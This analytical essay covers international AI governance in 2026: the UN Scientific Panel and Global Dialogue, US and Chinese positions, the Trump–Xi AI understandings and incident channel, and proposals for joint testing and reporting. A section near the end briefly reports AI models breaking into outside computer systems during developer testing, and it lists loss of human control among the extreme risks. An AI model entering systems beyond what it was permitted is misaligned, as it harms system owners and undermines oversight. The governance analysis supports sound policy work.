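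The American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and also argued that the UN had no business setting up either the Panel or the Global Dialogue. Changing the Panel's members might address the first objection, but neither different experts nor better forecasts would address the second. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, replied to such doubts in Geneva by citing the UN Charter, which commits members to solve international problems together.

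The United States also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report after backing the first edition. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had named, did not explain the decision. The officials may have disliked the content, or they may have been following a wider policy. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

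Backing the report would have committed Washington to very little because, according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton still helped write it, and the leading American companies still reviewed it. The withdrawal therefore took little expertise away from the report, but made it harder for other governments to cite the findings as common ground with Washington.

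China takes part in both bodies. It nominated an adviser to the Safety Report, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are senior advisers to the report. Haitao Song and Jian Wang are the Chinese members of the UN Panel. Song presented the findings on governance in Geneva and, according to the transcript, added that China's cooperation with the UN had empowered developing countries. The Panel's written findings on governance do not include this claim, so the other members had not endorsed it.

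Chinese experts' participation is weaker than government acceptance, because no Chinese official has to act on their conclusions. But it gives the government access to people who know how the evidence was weighed, and whom it may trust more than foreign scientists. The American government has cut itself off from this access in the Safety Report. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the UN Panel despite their government's vote.

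### What delegations said in Geneva

The Global Dialogue opened on 6 July 2026, with more than 4,000 people registered and more than 170 countries represented. Guterres told them they now had "a shared base of evidence". Most national speakers had three minutes, and heads of state and government had five.

Several speakers praised the report. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, called it useful and said it would help political leaders make the right choices. Lesotho's deputy prime minister welcomed its evidence-based approach and its conclusion that AI's effects depend on policy as well as technology. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, said the report confirmed concerns its members had raised all along. She mentioned the concentration of computing power, data and expertise, and the unequal capacity to govern AI. The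 leaders of Estonia, Poland and Kazakhstan spoke mostly about their own programmes and values.

These speakers endorsed the Panel's findings about the present, especially about inequality. None of them cited the three stages or the doubling time. Governments also find it easy to accept findings that support what they already want. A better test would be whether the Group of 77 still welcomed a report that found the gap in access closing, or whether an AI exporter changed its policy because of an unwelcome finding.

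The people presenting the science also went further than the report. The Panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and its report contains no specific recommendations. But Bengio told delegates that in his opinion the current path was "seriously dangerous" and that governments needed to wake up. Guterres cited the Panel's evidence and then asked for common safety baselines, limits on AI in high-stakes decisions and a pledge to protect children. Both men were entitled to say so, but an American official who already suspected that the science was a first step towards UN regulation would have found some support for that in the speeches.

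### The forecasts outside the mandate

The General Assembly limited the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The Panel applies this limit strictly. It can study whether AI helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, but it excludes chemical and biological misuse that concerns military activity.

The limit excludes many of the forecasts that matter most to rival governments. Officials in Washington and Beijing want to know whether AI will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and when. Mutual optimism about a race, which the theory of war treats as one obstacle to a deal, depends partly on the same question. The Panel can report that the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China 35, but it cannot estimate what a lead would be worth in a war. Both governments could therefore accept its entire report without becoming less afraid of each other.

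Much of the evidence has military uses anyway. The Panel reports that in one test of 1,507 tasks, the best models could reproduce 83% of known software flaws, up from 23% a year earlier. A military planner would want to know whether such skills favour the attacker and whether one state could use them to disable another's defences. The Panel can report the score but cannot address those questions.

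Excluding military AI probably made the Panel possible. Governments would have been unlikely to create it by consensus if foreign scientists could examine their weapons programmes. Most of the evidence on those programmes is secret, so a UN forecast of military AI based only on public sources might have been worse than none.

Despite the limit, leaders discuss military AI in a forum whose scientists are not allowed to assess it. Guterres said in Geneva that AI "does not respect that line", because the same models and chips are now used on the battlefield, and he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Frieden asked for binding rules on military AI wherever voluntary principles fall short. The Safety Report has no chapter on military uses either, so governments must rely on their own agencies, whose estimates they seldom share.

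### Selection, money and shared sources

Critics doubt that the Panel is as independent as its name suggests. Before the February vote, diplomats from developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the Panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any such influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The two sides compromised on a vague resolution that left out how the Panel would set its own rules.

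Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee, whom Ukraine's representative linked to the management of a leading state-owned bank, shows that selection can damage trust before the experts write anything. The Council on Foreign Relations also points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The Panel's defenders can reply that members declare their independence, that neither one member nor four can dictate the report to all 40, and that excluding industry would remove some of the people who understand the technology best. These are good answers to the fear that one member might control the report, but they do not address the worry that a few members might soften it, which only a record of how the Panel handles objections could settle.

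Tucker, Dignum and colleagues ask for this kind of record in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They want the Panel to say how it decides when members disagree, describe minority positions and use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. Britain's representative had made a similar request in February. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is unlikely to want it to fail.

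The Panel's funding raises similar doubts. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, paid for the Panel's work or supported it in kind. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel has not published the amounts, any conditions attached to the support, or declarations of its members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence that donors controlled the report. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

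The Panel's conclusions give little sign of favouring those companies. It wrote that the assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill", and its first brief was about an incident at OpenAI. But a critic could say that some donors want governments to worry about advanced AI, so harsh conclusions do not prove independence. Publishing the amounts, conditions and interests would take little effort and would resolve much of the doubt about independence. Paying for the Panel from the UN's regular budget would create another problem, because the United States and China are the largest contributors to that budget.

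The two assessment bodies also share people. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, notes that in 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. One reason the government gave was his role as chair of the Safety Report. Each arrangement may be proper on its own, but few people can check all of them together.

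For forecasting, the more serious problem is double counting. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, and both rely on METR and Epoch AI. Suppose again that a government gives a danger a 5% probability, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Its estimate should rise to 17%. If it then treats a second report based on the same evidence as independent confirmation, its estimate will rise to 46% instead of staying at 17%. An assessment body could prevent this by stating which of its conclusions rest on new evidence.

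The overlap extends beyond these two bodies. Common Dreams reported that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, planned to hold the first meeting of an AI commission in the same week as the Dialogue. The commission's members include the heads of Salesforce and Amazon. A government that dislikes one UN body's advice may soon be able to turn to another UN body for different advice.

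Companies also supply much of the evidence. The UN Panel complains that developers design most safety tests and that governments mainly see the results developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel relies on the same kind of evidence for its claims about capability. For example, the Panel's account of AI systems that find software flaws draws heavily on Anthropic's publications. The Panel had little choice, since outsiders cannot test a model without access to it, and it also cites Mozilla, which used one of the models to fix its Firefox browser. The Panel could still mark which figures come from developers and which someone else has checked.

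Some of the complaints conflict. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel gives too much space to advanced AI and catastrophe and too little to present harms, though most of its seven groups worked on subjects such as health, work, human rights and children. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that even the Panel's attempt to define AI neutrally is political. Ressa, by contrast, presented the report as the minimum of what the Panel's members were worried about. No choice of emphasis would satisfy all of them, so the Panel has a reason to explain its choice openly.

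### Agreeing on research instead

The Singapore Consensus of 2026 seeks agreement on research priorities instead of predictions. The effort began in April 2025, when more than 100 researchers met in Singapore, including some from leading American companies and Chinese universities. They sorted the technical problems into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems once they are in use. Bengio helped organise this meeting too.

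People with very different forecasts can agree on such a list because research costs much less than restraint. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost a government 100 units, and research costing 1 unit would halve the chance of it. After subtracting its cost, the research is worth 1.5 units to a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and 19 units to one that puts it at 40%. Any government that puts the chance above 2% should fund the research, whereas immediate restraint in the earlier trigger-clause example made sense only above 10%.

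Rival governments also have reasons to share some safety research. An American company loses little if a Chinese laboratory learns to stop its AI agents from breaking into other people's systems, and both countries would need ways to verify compliance with a treaty before they could trust it. Other safety research is harder to share, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

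The list has weaknesses as a basis for diplomacy. Researchers have an interest in recommending research, and governments can fund all of it without limiting anything. The list also doesn't specify when a government should stop studying a danger and act on it. To decide that, officials would still need a forecast or an agreed warning sign. The researchers in Singapore also did not represent the US or Chinese government.

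## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

The researchers who met in Singapore did not speak for Washington or Beijing, but the two governments have reached several understandings about AI since 2024. They did so without a shared forecast and while describing AI in incompatible ways. Most of these understandings require very little of either government, which helps explain how they reached them.

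### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 talks, calls this affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by then.

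A government can refuse to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon whether it thinks AI will soon outperform its generals or never will. This promise was also easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to hand over that decision.

The promise did not address the harder problem of leaders relying on AI advice. A president might receive an AI system's warning of incoming missiles, along with a recommended response, and have only minutes to decide. A president who follows the recommendation is still formally in control. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to see how far its leaders rely on AI.

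American and Chinese delegations held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China saw the dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States saw it as a way to manage AI risks. In *From Geneva*, a 2026 podcast with Edelman, Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. A better forecast would not have resolved that difference. The dialogue lapsed when the American administration changed.

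### Talks resume in 2026

Anonymous officials credited a new AI model, Anthropic's Mythos, with restarting the talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm over the model in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. If that is right, both governments reacted to the same evidence in the same way, without an assessment body to interpret it. But the officials may have simplified the reasons for the change of policy, so this is only suggestive.

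Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Zhu reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished.

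To keep advanced models from terrorists under such a protocol, Chinese companies would have to change how they release them, while American companies would mainly have to prevent theft. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run a model, so anyone can download them. American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and can turn away suspicious customers. Brookings lists open-source models among the issues that the two governments still need to address.

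The first official AI talks of Trump's second term took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The analyst Paul Triolo expected the negotiators to start by defining basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. On 24 September Trump said he expected no move towards guardrails. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

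Two days later, both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements together, and they are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's version does not reflect that agreement. The difference is harmless if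 both names cover the same systems, as Trump's order on the new name implies. It would matter if Chinese officials took "super intelligence" to mean only systems far beyond today's, because they might then consider an accident with an ordinary model too minor to report.

### A warning channel without a threshold

Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats at the talks before the September summit, but each government decides for itself what threatens its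 security.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A badly specified channel could make this worse. Suppose an AI agent from one country disrupts a power company in the other, and the victim's government thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. It also thinks its rival would send a warning after 90% of accidents, and a false warning after 30% of deliberate attacks to pass them off as accidents. A warning would then lower the government's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate to 25%, and silence would raise it to about 88%.

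If the rival's companies noticed only half of their accidents in time, the rival would warn after 45% of them. A government that knew this and heard nothing would put the probability of a deliberate attack at 56%. But if it still assumed that the rival warned after 90% of accidents, it would misread more than half of all accidents as almost certain attacks. Without the channel, its estimate would have stayed at 50%. The two governments therefore need to know how quickly companies report to each of them, as well as what counts as an incident.

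### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In October, officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be among the results of the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (The Star, 2026). The two met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The table compares what American officials said afterwards with the account from China's state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026).

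| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "AI" for Xi's remarks, "super intelligence" for Trump's |
| Safety | Trump: both leaders think at least "minimum guardrails" are good | Xi: the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks |
| Human control | Bessent: both leaders agreed that AI must not act alone in major military actions | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
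| Military use of AI | The subject of the agreement Bessent described | Not mentioned |
| Cooperation | Trump: both leaders have a strong interest in the subject | Trump: the two countries should cooperate more on AI, energy and farm products |
| Regulation | Trump: opposes strong rules and will not allow them | Not mentioned |

The two accounts are compatible. Xi's remark about human control is broader than the pledge Bessent described, and China had already asked for humans to make the final decision in military uses of AI, so it is quite plausible that Xi agreed to the pledge. But in the Chinese account Xi called for human control, whereas Bessent said both leaders accepted it.

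In a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also described the pledge in three different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should start without a human. The first version would prohibit a ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically, while the third would allow a general to launch a thousand drones that choose their own targets. Negotiators in Geneva spent years on this difference, and the two presidents appear to have left it unresolved.

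BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Eight weeks earlier, in September, Trump had expected no guardrails, and he gave no new forecast to explain the change.

Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that day promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima pledge and extend it to Russia, but ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026) lists its four points as nuclear risk, UN reform, oil supplies and the International Criminal Court.

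The next table sets out the public basis for each understanding.

| Understanding | Who has stated it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear use (November 2024) | Both governments, in writing | Any means of checking, and limits on AI that advises leaders |
| Protocol on terrorists and rogue actors (May 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | A published text, a list of models and a rule for open ones |
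| Regular dialogue (May and September 2026) | Both governments, in writing | A published joint agenda |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments, in writing | A definition, a threshold, staff and a procedure |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump, in an interview | Any content |
| Humans in major military actions (November 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | A joint text, a meaning for "major" and any means of checking |

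The United States and China have put in writing the commitments that limit them least. These commitments still have some value, since a working communication channel could prevent a crisis. But they are weak evidence that rivals can accept burdensome limits on AI without a shared forecast.

### Chips, rules and the next summit

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

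When he described the military pledge, Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He argued that the pledge had nothing to do with competition. The pledge and the chip controls are compatible in principle, because the pledge concerns how armies use AI and the controls concern how good China's AI can become, but Chinese officials have to judge American intentions from both.

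Bessent defended the controls partly with a forecast that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". A panel could study that forecast, and Chinese officials would have a strong interest in the result. But they would object to the controls even if the forecast were right, because the controls would do China more damage if its chipmakers were far behind.

Trump's opposition to global rules limits what the dialogue can become. After the September summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs will probably take up much of their time, because the two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (Ng,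 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The governments had also promised another session of their AI dialogue in November. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions one. The clearest sign of progress in Miami would be a statement on military AI that both governments publish with identical wording.

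### How far the agreement on extreme risks goes

The GCSP commentary argues that the major powers agree about AI's worst dangers but disagree about almost everything else in AI. It lists four dangers: cyberattacks that escalate, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape human control. As evidence, it cites laws, draft laws and technical frameworks from the United States, China, the EU, South Korea, Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates.

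Much of this evidence comes from sources other than the American and Chinese governments. The commentary relies partly on state laws and a discussion draft of a bill in Congress for the United States, and partly on the practice of a laboratory in Shanghai for China. The documents show that people in many countries worry about similar things, but not how likely each government thinks these dangers are or what it would give up to prevent them.

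The claim is strongest for biological weapons, because the two governments' public accounts of AI overlap most on misuse by non-state actors. Edelman, who has taken part in seven years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, says the Chinese side is also worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism. A paper from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that neither country would benefit if small groups gained capabilities that once required a state laboratory.

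The two governments agree about cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists but suspect each other. They seem to disagree about manipulation. The Trump administration has asked for references to misinformation to be removed from the US government's framework for AI risk, while China treats hostile foreign content as a security threat. Both governments talk about human control of AI, but Trump has publicly mocked the idea that AI could kill everyone.

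So the claim holds well for one danger and partly for another. In both cases, the United States and China agree about harm from third parties that neither expects to benefit from. That makes cooperation worthwhile even if one government thinks an attack is much more likely than the other does. They find it harder to agree about a decisive lead in AI, because each might hope to gain that lead itself.

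### Whether the test incidents moved either government

During 2026, AI models repeatedly entered external computer systems while their developers were testing them. The UN Panel studied one such break-in, at Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model reached non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. Anthropic described four more break-ins in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

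Trump and Xi agreed to the talks in May, and American officials were already discussing an emergency channel, so these incidents can't explain why the talks resumed. The incidents may have influenced what the governments discussed in September, when the United States proposed its alert system. That month, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, by the Chinese scholar Xiao (2026), cited the growing number of incidents as a reason to talk. According to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

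Timing alone cannot show that the incidents changed policy, and Trump's remark in September about leaving AI where it was suggests they had not changed his policy. Better evidence would be an instruction to officials that cites an incident, or a negotiating proposal that changed after one. The most convincing evidence would be a new rule requiring companies to tell their own government quickly when a model enters an outside system, because the channel cannot work without such a rule. If either government later used the channel for such an incident, that would also show it took the danger seriously.

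### Measuring together instead of predicting together

Several proposals would let the two governments cooperate by measuring AI systems and recording accidents, without having to agree on when more dangerous systems will arrive.

American and Chinese experts could test AI models together, much as American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. But the most important tests are sensitive. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains expert questions and answers that could help a weapons programme. A third country that both governments trusted could hold the questions and report only whether a model passed.

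In November 2024, government testing bodies from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a joint test of a public model from Meta, partly to learn how small differences in method affect results. They belonged to an international network that did not include China. In 2025 the American body reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Chinese officials had no part in that testing, including the choice of tasks, so they had little reason to accept the results.

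Common incident reporting would build on the channel the two governments have already agreed to create. The GCSP commentary suggests a 72-hour reporting deadline and a shared definition of incidents that would include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and serious loss of control. New York's RAISE Act sets a similar deadline, California also requires companies to report critical incidents, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting. These rules give governments some practice, but they cover companies reporting to domestic authorities, which is different from governments reporting to a rival.

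The commentary compares this to aviation, where companies report safety problems promptly. All airlines gain when flying becomes safer, but a government that reports an AI accident may reveal a weakness that its rival can exploit. It would be most tempted to hide accidents involving secret or military models, which might be the most dangerous. Seventy-two hours would also be far too long to wait in a crisis. The governments could send immediate warnings about accidents that cross a border and slower, less detailed reports about the rest.

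Capability thresholds would be the most demanding option because they would work as trigger clauses, imposing duties such as a safety test before release once a model crossed them. The commentary favours a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 arithmetic operations in training, combined with evidence of abilities well beyond earlier models. It notes that South Korean rules and a Chinese technical framework already use figures near 10^26. Governments can estimate computing power more easily than capability, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. If the amount needed fell threefold each year, a model equal to one that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take only about 10^25 in 2028. It would then fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous.

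Testing directly for the dangerous ability would avoid this problem, but the results may be unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could choose caution and accept the burden itself. Two rival governments would probably disagree about an unclear result, especially if only one of them had to act on it. They would need to decide beforehand whether a developer must prove that its model is below the threshold or an inspector must prove that it is above.
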